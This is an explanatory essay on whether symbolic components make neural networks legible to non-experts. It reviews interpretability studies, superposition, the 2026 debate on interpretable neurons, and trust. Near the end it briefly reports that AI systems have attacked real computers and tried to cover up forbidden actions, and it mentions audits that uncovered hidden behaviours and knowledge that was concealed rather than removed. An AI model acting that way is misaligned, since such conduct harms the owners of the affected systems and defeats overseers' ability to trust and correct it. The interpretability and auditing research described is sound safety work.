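# Whether symbolic components make neural networks understandable to non-experts

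## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A neural network is a program that computes its output through layers of weighted sums. Most current AI systems, including the models behind chatbots, are neural networks, and their builders often cannot say why a network gave one answer and not another. A common proposal is to add a symbolic component, which applies explicit operations to discrete, named items such as concepts, rules or lines of a program. Supporters expect this to help people without technical training in particular, since everyone already reasons with names and rules.

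An email filter shows the difference. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts incoming messages into legitimate and fraudulent. If it uses a neural network, the program first turns each message into a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, for example by counting how often each word occurs. Every unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

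h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The results of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces a single number, say 0.93, which the program treats as the probability of fraud. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs match how people have already sorted a large set of emails. The word counts at the start and the probability at the end have names, but the values in between do not. For example, unit 212 may hold the value 0.83, but the program doesn't record what that value measures.

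A symbolic filter for the same job could use three named items: "asks for a password", "address does not match the company named" and "sender is in the address book". One rule might mark a message as fraudulent if it asks for a password and the address does not match, unless the sender is in the address book. An office worker could apply that rule by hand. It is harder to decide whether a message "asks for a password" when the fraudster has phrased the request in a way no programmer foresaw, and neural networks are good at this. A neuro-symbolic system combines the two, for instance with a network that detects the named items and rules that use them to decide whether the message is fraudulent.

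The claim is that adding symbolic components makes large neural networks understandable to non-experts. A non-expert here is anyone without training in machine learning or formal logic, even a fraud investigator with thirty years on the job.

### Legible to whom, and for what

As it stands, the claim is too vague to be right or wrong because "understandable" has no agreed measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and complained that researchers mostly judged it by some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, offered a practical solution. Designers cannot set interpretability directly, so they have to change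 things like the number of inputs or whether the model's workings are visible, and then measure what people do. In their view, users' behaviour should determine what counts as interpretable, rather than the designer's intuition. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, reached a compatible position from philosophy, treating understanding as a set of abilities.

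Here, a system is legible to a particular reader, for a particular task, if a test shows that the reader can predict what it will do, notice its errors or learn its rule. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) gives the example of a car's message log, which may explain the car's behaviour to an engineer but not to an average driver. Its standard is a typical member of the group, so an explanation does not fail because one driver cannot read a map. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of an explanation, all of which name a recipient, and proposes its own version, which adds a context and a goal.

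*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles around a machine learning system, from its creators to the people whose data trained it. Four kinds of reader are enough for the present question. The developer of the email filter wants to find faults and improve accuracy. An expert in the field of use, here the fraud investigator, knows what real fraud looks like and wants to compare the filter's reasons with her own. An ordinary user, such as an employee with a full inbox, wants to know whether to open a message. A person affected by the filter's decisions, such as a small supplier whose invoices keep landing in the fraud folder, never sees the filter and wants to know what to change or how to object.

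These readers can want incompatible things. Tomsett and colleagues noted that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. The problem is worse for the email filter, because its decisions also affect fraudsters, and a rule list that helps the honest supplier helps the fraudsters too.

Researchers often merge the last three kinds of reader into one "end user". In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) objected that a doctor and a patient are both end users of a diagnostic tool but know different things and need different explanations. They proposed recording separately what a reader knows about machine learning, the field and the surrounding situation, and what the reader is trying to do. They also observed that when researchers don't specify who a method is for, it tends to be clearest to the people who built it. Symbolic components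 run the same risk, because most people cannot read logical notation even though it has names and explicit rules.

### Four tests

Experimenters have several ways to find out whether a reader understands a system. For the email filter they would look like this:

- Predicting the output: the participant sees a new email and says how the filter will sort it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation. In a variant, counterfactual simulation, the participant says what would have to change in the email for the filter to sort it differently.
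- Spotting errors: the participant picks out the emails that the filter has sorted wrongly.
- Applying the learned rule to new cases: the experimenter takes the filter and its explanations away, and the participant sorts fresh emails alone.
- Relying on the system appropriately: the participant sees the filter's verdict and makes the final decision. A good score means following the filter when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

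An experiment using these tests can refute the claim. If the claim is true, non-experts given the system with its symbolic component should do better on them than similar people given the same system without it.

Suppose the filter is right about 95 emails in 100. A participant who is very good at recognising fraud will predict the filter's output about 95 times in 100 while knowing nothing about how it works. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by using equal shares of cases that the model got right and wrong. They also tested people on cases other than the explained ones, compared their scores with their own earlier scores on unexplained examples, and required an answer every time. Under these conditions, only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped. One improved prediction on tables of personal data by about 11 percentage points, and another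 improved counterfactual prediction by about 10. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had each taken a course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal required that background because the explanations relied on probabilities, so even these two results are weak evidence about lay readers.

Success on one test does not guarantee success on another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated New York apartment prices using a simple statistical model (a weighted sum, with no neural network involved), whose weights were shown to only some of them. Those who saw a model with only two inputs and visible weights were best at predicting its output, but they were no better at following it when doing so would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights were also worse at correcting the model's large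 mistakes on unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This effect essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out the unusual apartments, which suggests that the visible numbers had drawn attention away from the apartment itself.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found a similar gap. Their participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given share, with advice from a simulated AI. One explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four similar plates. When participants had to predict the AI's answer, they scored 64% with either explanation. When they made the decision themselves and the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredient list. The ingredient list is closer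 to a symbolic component, and the prediction test alone would not have revealed its weakness.

Appropriate reliance is the test closest to what most people want from a system, but it measures more than understanding. The fraud investigator may correctly overrule the filter because she knows fraud, even if she has no idea how the filter works. Prediction measures understanding more directly, but it is more artificial because it forces people to study explanations they might ignore at work.

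Most research on explainable AI includes none of these tests. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject in a database search and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. The true share is surely higher, because the count includes only papers whose title or abstract used phrases like "user evaluation". Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences that put the share at one in five.

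### Why asking people is not enough

The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask participants whether they understood. Some of the studies that Suh and colleagues counted as human evaluations did little more than ask a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was explainable. These answers can be unreliable because people overestimate their own grasp of how things work. Psychologists call this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Information That Matters* (2024) identifies it as an obstacle for people trying to understand algorithmic decisions.

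Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, showed how little it takes to satisfy people. They had 189 Americans practise choosing the best age at which to claim a state pension. One group got useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payment. Another got empty ones, to the effect that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group got none. All of them then faced new cases without help. The group with empty explanations did no better than the group with none, and worse than the group with useful ones, yet both explained groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent. (The useful explanations were not a triumph either: they beat no explanation on the bonus money participants earned, but not clearly on the average error in years.)

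Ratings do carry some information. In the same study, people who felt better prepared by the practice tended to make smaller errors, with a correlation of about 0.39. But they gave this rating after seeing their error on each test answer, so they may have been reporting their scores.

The clearest evidence comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its 200 participants, about a third of whom had a technical background, learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. Each curve came with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the stretch that supposedly determined the classification. Some participants saw heatmaps that covered exactly the right stretch, while others saw heatmaps shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the overlay fell on it. At 55%, the average prediction score was 52.5%, barely better than guessing, yet 37% of that group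 agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Across the whole study, no self-rating had a correlation above 0.24 with the prediction score.

### Faithful, persuasive, local, global

The shifted heatmaps looked just like the correct ones, and participants had no way to check them. The same worry applies to real explanations. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output, and persuasive if it makes people accept the output. It can have either property without the other. Suppose the network in the email filter has come to rely on a footer that happened to appear in many fraudulent training emails. Nearly everyone would find the false explanation "suspicious sender address" more convincing than the true one, "contains this footer".

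It is easy to produce explanations that persuade people but misrepresent how a model works. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when given misleading explanations than when given truthful ones that exposed the bias. Explanations in the form of rules can also mislead. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations using rules or examples often led people to rely more on an AI's predictions even when the predictions were wrong. According to studies reviewed in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people pick up flawed reasoning from bad explanations even when the AI's advice is good, and they keep it after they stop working with the AI.

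Leue and colleagues would therefore define an explanation as something that must be correct. That seems a reasonable minimum, but a correct explanation can still leave people unable to understand the system. When Baer and colleagues showed participants fully correct heatmaps, the participants predicted 69% of the AI's decisions on average. Of the 51 participants, 23 got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used.

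Explanations also differ in scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim call an explanation local if it gives the reasons for one decision and global if it describes how the system behaves in general. In a symbolic filter, the rule that caught an email is a local explanation, which may be all that the supplier with the missing invoice needs. Someone checking the filter for bias needs a global explanation, such as the full rule list. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites several studies in which non-experts drew conclusions about the whole system from explanations of single decisions. For example, an employee who learns that the filter stopped one message because it asked for a password may conclude that the filter stops every such message, and then trust the next one that gets through.

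## Why neural networks are hard to understand and what scale changes

The developer of the email filter can look up every weight and recompute the 0.83 in unit 212 with a pocket calculator, and still not know what it stands for. Researchers call units like this one neurons, and they use "feature" for any property of the input that a network has learned to detect, whether or not it has a name. The developer can't translate neurons into features because there are too many neurons, one feature may involve many of them, and some features may have no name.

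### Too many parts, shared parts and nameless features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small language model (a network that predicts the next word of a text) with a single layer of 512 neurons. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, that layer would have 2⁵¹² possible states, a 155-digit number and too many for anyone to examine one at a time. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to understand such a layer except by breaking it into independent parts that make sense on their own, so that a few hundred or a few thousand short descriptions cover all the combinations.

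Many single neurons in that model seemed unsuitable as parts, though they would be the obvious choice. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to a mixture of things that look unrelated. A single concept can also be spread across many neurons. In the email filter, a request for a password might slightly change the activity of forty neurons, none of which would look like a password detector.

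A network may also use features that people have no name for. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as a property that people can understand, but decided against it. They gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold detected an important chemical structure that chemists didn't yet understand, that structure would still be a feature. The email filter could likewise separate fraud from honest mail using a mixture of spacing, sentence length and time of day. An accurate description of that mixture might fill a page, and any short name for it would be partly wrong.

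### Five features in two neurons

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) still treats superposition as a core obstacle.

Two neurons produce two values, so every email becomes a point in a plane. Two features could each have their own axis, but training can fit in five by giving them directions 72° apart, like lines from the center of a regular pentagon to its corners. Feature A is "asks for a password", B is "mentions an invoice", C is "contains a link", and D and E are two others. A later layer calculates a value for each feature by multiplying each neuron's value by a number specific to that neuron and feature, then adding the two products.

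| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading when only A is present | Reading when A and C are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If an email contains only A, its neighbours B and E each get a false reading of cos 72° = 0.31. The next layer can easily remove these by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves A at 0.69 and the other readings at zero. This correction fails when A and C occur together, because their effects partly cancel and B gets the highest reading despite being absent. The layer then registers an invoice in an email that only asks for a password and contains a link.

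How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five appears independently in one email out of ten, two or more will occur together in about 8% of emails. If each appears in one email out of a hundred, that happens in only about one email in a thousand, so the network can store five features in two neurons with little interference.

Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement by training tiny networks on artificial data with five features. When features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because a layer with n neurons has only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly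 perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

All five features in the table affect neuron 1's value. A value of 0.31 could therefore mean B, E or a weakly active A, and you can tell which only by checking the other neuron.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks, and four years later *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons may also have other causes. Bricken and colleagues described a network with one on-off neuron and four features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts the word after that feature perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two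 features, the network always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the error, so it produces the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that designers can't get neurons with one meaning each just by forcing few of them to be active at once.

### Whether larger networks have less readable parts

People often assume that larger networks are harder to understand. This could mean that each part is less clear or only that there are more parts, and researchers have measured the two separately.

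Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the best test of clarity in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, recruiting more than 1,900 crowd workers to judge 767 units from nine image classifiers. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is a prediction test of the kind described earlier, applied to a single unit instead of a whole system. The task needed no technical knowledge, and every participant practised first.

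The smallest network, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters (its weights and constants), and the largest has 89 million. One pair of models was also trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither network size nor the extra training data made a practical difference. With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Participants did slightly worse with the two newest designs than with GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a bigger network would have enough units to give each feature its own.

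The 80% score came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two test photographs were the most and least activating ones in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation, and scores fell sharply. When the examples were synthetic images, generated to activate the unit as much as possible, scores fell almost to chance. So participants had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but had little idea how it responds to other images. They also never had to put the unit's feature into words, and may often have succeeded by matching colours and shapes.

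These networks are small compared with current language models. The newest comparison of current models counts their active parts but doesn't test how understandable those parts are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the test switched off the weakest neurons and measured how many had to stay on to keep the model's prediction error within 2.9% of its normal value. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of conventional design, by factors of 6.1, 2.3 and 1.4, though these families cover narrower ranges of size.

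One line of evidence suggests that even the number of things to read stays small. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) studied how a network's output changes when parts of its input are masked, without examining its neurons. They took ten words or phrases from a prompt and computed the output for all 2¹⁰ combinations of masked and unmasked items. Then they fitted a sum of simple logical terms, each of which adds a fixed amount to the output. An AND term counts if all its words are present, and an OR term counts if at least one is. For an email, one term might add to the fraud score only if "password" and "urgent" both appear. Out of 2,048 possible terms, an average of 10 to 79 had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The top 100 terms reproduced the outputs almost exactly (R² of 0.997). The number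 of terms with a noticeable effect stayed roughly stable as models grew, including for language models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract rules from a network, but its scope is narrow. Each list of terms describes one email, with only ten of its words allowed to vary, so the next email needs a new list. Some terms do recur across inputs. In a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs, a dictionary of 100 terms covered 83% of the terms found. Each list is also a surrogate, meaning that it imitates the network's outputs without describing the steps that led to them. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people could use a list of 79 logical terms.

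Zimmermann and colleagues found that scale did not improve clarity and at most reduced it slightly, though the models they tested were far smaller than today's. The evidence is much stronger that the number of active neurons grows with scale in language models. A symbolic component that only gave the parts better names would not reduce that number.

### The 2026 case for readable neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the idea that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily. He had helped to create that idea. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a group of connected neurons in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. This finding became the original example of superposition, but Cammarata now thinks they misinterpreted it, because no later neuron uses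 that combination of dog neurons as a signal for a car.

Researchers who studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, at the same size and on the same data, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Small versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If this holds generally, bigger networks have more parts because they represent finer distinctions.

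Cammarata thinks many neurons that look polysemantic started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the mixture baffling. A famous neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata traced this to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a story in MIT Technology Review. In that case the neuron had one meaning all along, and researchers had looked for it among names of objects.

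Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He calls his essay informal and a working hypothesis, and says that the numbers depend on how broadly one defines "one thing" and whether one counts weak activity. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to voyages in general.

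Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, tested neurons in a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity on each token raised the model's error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the others, although some were truly polysemantic. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another AI model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. inneratom-ai later objected that the 92.2% figure leaves out a group of neurons that are always on in this model. With that group included, about 18% of the active neurons remained, more than twice the original share.

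Researchers outside Goodfire had reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than artificially extracted features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published in November, came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap also studied what the neuron then contributes to the model's output, and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

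One neuron in Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, is active in texts about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron's effect is simple because in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so facts are spread over many parts of the model. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

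Some specialists remain unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and the 90% don't strictly contradict each other, just as a reader can know what most words in a legal code mean and still have no idea what the code permits. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. The post also recalled that people started this research to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tested.

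The tests by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap are strong enough that arguments for symbols can no longer safely rely on the premise that "neurons are meaningless". The 90% figure is less certain, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check it.

### Why a complete account has proved difficult

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by splitting them into understandable components and describing how those components interact. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) announced that the team had moved towards safety research that can be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a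 year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explained.

Anthropic's decision was partly a response to urgency, not purely an admission of defeat. Lindsey said investigators need tools now because AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Still, the older programme had run into serious problems. To get around superposition, Bricken and colleagues had trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, that re-expresses a layer's activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They turned the 512 neurons of their small model into 4,096 features for close study, and into as many as 131,072 in other runs. The new features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but they reproduced the original activity only approximately.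 Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers put such a reconstruction back into one layer of a language model, the model usually performed like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The features had therefore left out information the model was using. A full account would need reconstructions in many layers, and the errors could add up.

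Readable accounts can also be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that predicted human emotions. The scanner's software had made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. The paper collects similar cases from AI research, in which common methods, including sparse autoencoders, gave plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and had learned nothing. Specialists, as well as lay readers, can therefore mistake a persuasive explanation for a faithful one.

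Working with neurons directly avoids one of these problems, because neurons are the network's own parts and nothing is lost in reconstruction, but it doesn't reduce the number of neurons to understand.

### What a non-expert could do with readable neurons

Even if every claim in Cammarata's essay is right and each neuron in a large language model has a short, accurate description, the small supplier whose invoices keep landing in the fraud folder would have too much to read to find out why. If the company's filter runs on the largest Gemma 3 model, about 286,000 neurons matter for each token of the invoice. At ten seconds per description, reading the descriptions for one token would take almost 800 hours, or about twenty working weeks.

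Someone therefore has to select and condense, and the supplier can't check the selection. Specialists can manage without a condensed version because they have a narrow question and tools to search the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models, and to show that several methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge had only hidden it. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. These uses help the supplier only indirectly, as a safety inspection helps someone who takes the lift.

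Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap relied on their own judgement, on automated tools and on AI models that read the descriptions. The crowd workers in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues are the closest match here to the non-experts in the claim, and they struggled as soon as the photographs became less extreme. Even a perfect score would have shown only that they understood one unit at a time, whereas the supplier is asking about a decision that thousands of units produced together.

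The 2026 findings also change what a symbolic component would have to contribute. If neurons already have meanings that people can put into words, names alone add little. A filter that decides by three named items is easier to understand because there are only three, and the supplier can go through them quickly. The disadvantage is that the filter cannot use anything the three items don't capture, including any useful feature for which nobody has a word.

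## How opacity affects trust

An employee who uses an email filter will never read descriptions of its neurons, but she has to decide whether to accept its classification of each message. Supporters of symbolic components expect readable parts to make people like her trust the system. Whether she should trust it more depends on how well the filter works.

In everyday talk, people often confuse trust with reliance and trustworthiness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help you when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting the filter's verdict on an email. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and for the filter it mostly means how often the verdicts are right. Any of these can change without the others. The employee may dislike the filter but follow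 it because her employer insists, or she may trust it because its verdicts usually match her own, even when both are wrong.

### Why more trust can mean more mistakes

Suppose fraudsters have changed their methods, and the filter is now right about only 60 emails in 100. The employee judging alone gets 75 right, and she does equally well on the emails that the filter gets right and on those it gets wrong. For a share t of the emails she adopts the filter's verdict without looking further, and she judges the rest herself. Out of 100 emails, she can expect to get this many right:

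60t + 75(1 − t) = 75 − 15t

If an explanation makes her trust the filter more, so that t rises from 0.2 to 0.8, her score falls from 72 to 63. If the filter were right 95% of the time, the same change would raise her score from 79 to 91.

| When she adopts the weak filter's verdict unexamined | Correct verdicts accepted (of 60) | Wrong verdicts overruled (of 40) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
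| For 20% of all emails | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| For 80% of all emails | 57 | 6 | 63 |
| For 80% of correct verdicts and 20% of wrong ones | 57 | 24 | 81 |

The last row shows appropriate reliance, or something close to it. She gets 81 emails right, more than she or the filter could alone. To do this, she needs an explanation that shows her which emails the filter has misclassified. If the explanation only makes her trust the filter more, she loses nine correct decisions.

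### Whether people distrust what they cannot understand

Some argue that opacity causes distrust because people can't see how a neural network reached its answer, so they can't tell whether it used the right information or treated everyone fairly. They then ignore advice that would have helped them. On this view, a symbolic component would let people see the reasons, so they would trust and use the system more.

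Some evidence suggests that opacity reduces trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study of machine learning in the public sector, in which several practitioners had trouble winning over their own organisations because they couldn't explain the systems.

But opacity by itself doesn't keep people from using AI systems. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth et al., 2026) notes that millions of people now talk to these systems as part of daily life. Such wide use is evidence that people rely on the systems, though some users may have little trust in them.

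Perhaps opacity should worry non-experts more than it does. Lift passengers don't understand the brakes, but they benefit from the knowledge of engineers who do. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that opacity makes people distrust AI.

Users' answers suggest that they care more about an AI system's results than about understanding it. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a 2026 survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, found that trust was associated with a feeling of understanding the system, but more strongly with a belief that the system was accurate. Explainability was also more closely linked to understanding among people who already knew more about AI, which weakens the hope that explanations will mostly help non-experts. The survey is limited because it relied on self-reports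 from a single point in time and included only AI users, so it missed anyone whom opacity had put off using AI entirely.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call it moderate in their summary and weak in the body, and "weak" seems fairer. With a correlation of that size, about 56% of people who find a system more explainable than average would also trust it more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

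Results vary a lot between studies. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, covers 20 papers on explainability. In several of them, explanations raised trust, particularly heatmaps in difficult visual tasks. In others, explanations slowed people down, added to their mental load, or left trust unchanged.

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a small 2026 experiment on medical diagnosis, compared four formats for explaining an AI's decisions, including a decision tree, which is a chain of questions that leads to an answer. Participants found the tree less tiring than highlighted text, a table or a flowchart. The format affected how much they trusted the AI, though less than the AI's reliability did, and made no significant difference to how often they got the diagnosis right.

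So opacity probably does lower trust, but only a little, and people seem to pay more attention to whether a system works.

### What explanations do to people's decisions

Trust matters mostly because it affects people's decisions, which researchers have measured directly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had AI advice without explanations.

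A difference of 0.09 is tiny. A person picked at random from the group with explanations would score higher than one picked from the group without them about 52.5% of the time. The true difference may be even smaller, because the effect was largest (0.28) in the studies with the most serious flaws in their methods. In the soundest studies it was 0.05, which could easily be chance. Haag also compared explanations that list the most influential inputs, show similar examples, or describe what would have to change, and found no significant difference among them.

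These findings are discouraging for explanations in general, but they bear less directly on symbolic components, because most of the studies used explanations that researchers had fitted to an already trained model. A system that decides by readable rules from the start might do better, but too few studies tested one to tell.

Gains and losses can also cancel out, leaving an average near zero. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of them with novice participants. The changes researchers tried, including explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

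*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations slightly improved how people relied on AI advice but did not measurably help them catch errors. Participants received the advice either as a single verdict or split up by the type of data behind it, and some also got a written explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the single verdict and by 3.8 points with the split advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gain came from people accepting more of the correct advice. Splitting up the advice gave participants more to inspect, but it measurably reduced how often they overruled wrong advice.

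The two-sided effect of trust in the numerical example also appears in experiments. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more willing to adopt its correct advice but worse at resisting its wrong advice. Trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in their overall reliance on the AI. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explained an AI's decisions in conversation and found the same trade-off. Participants also relied too much on the AI, perhaps partly because they felt they understood it better.

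At least one study suggests otherwise. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which researchers varied whether the advice given to clinicians was right. Explanations improved the clinicians' overall score, which counted both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. A clinician can check a stated reason against what she knows about the disease. The fraud investigator could do something similar with the email filter, but the ordinary employee often couldn't. If explanations worked because clinicians could make this check, the result won't apply to people who know neither AI nor the subject.

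Higher trust ratings for models that base their decisions on named concepts are likewise an improvement only if the trust is warranted.

### Whether people notice a transparent model's mistakes

The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues isolate the effect of seeing inside a model better than most studies do. All participants saw the same predictions, whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether its weights were visible or hidden.

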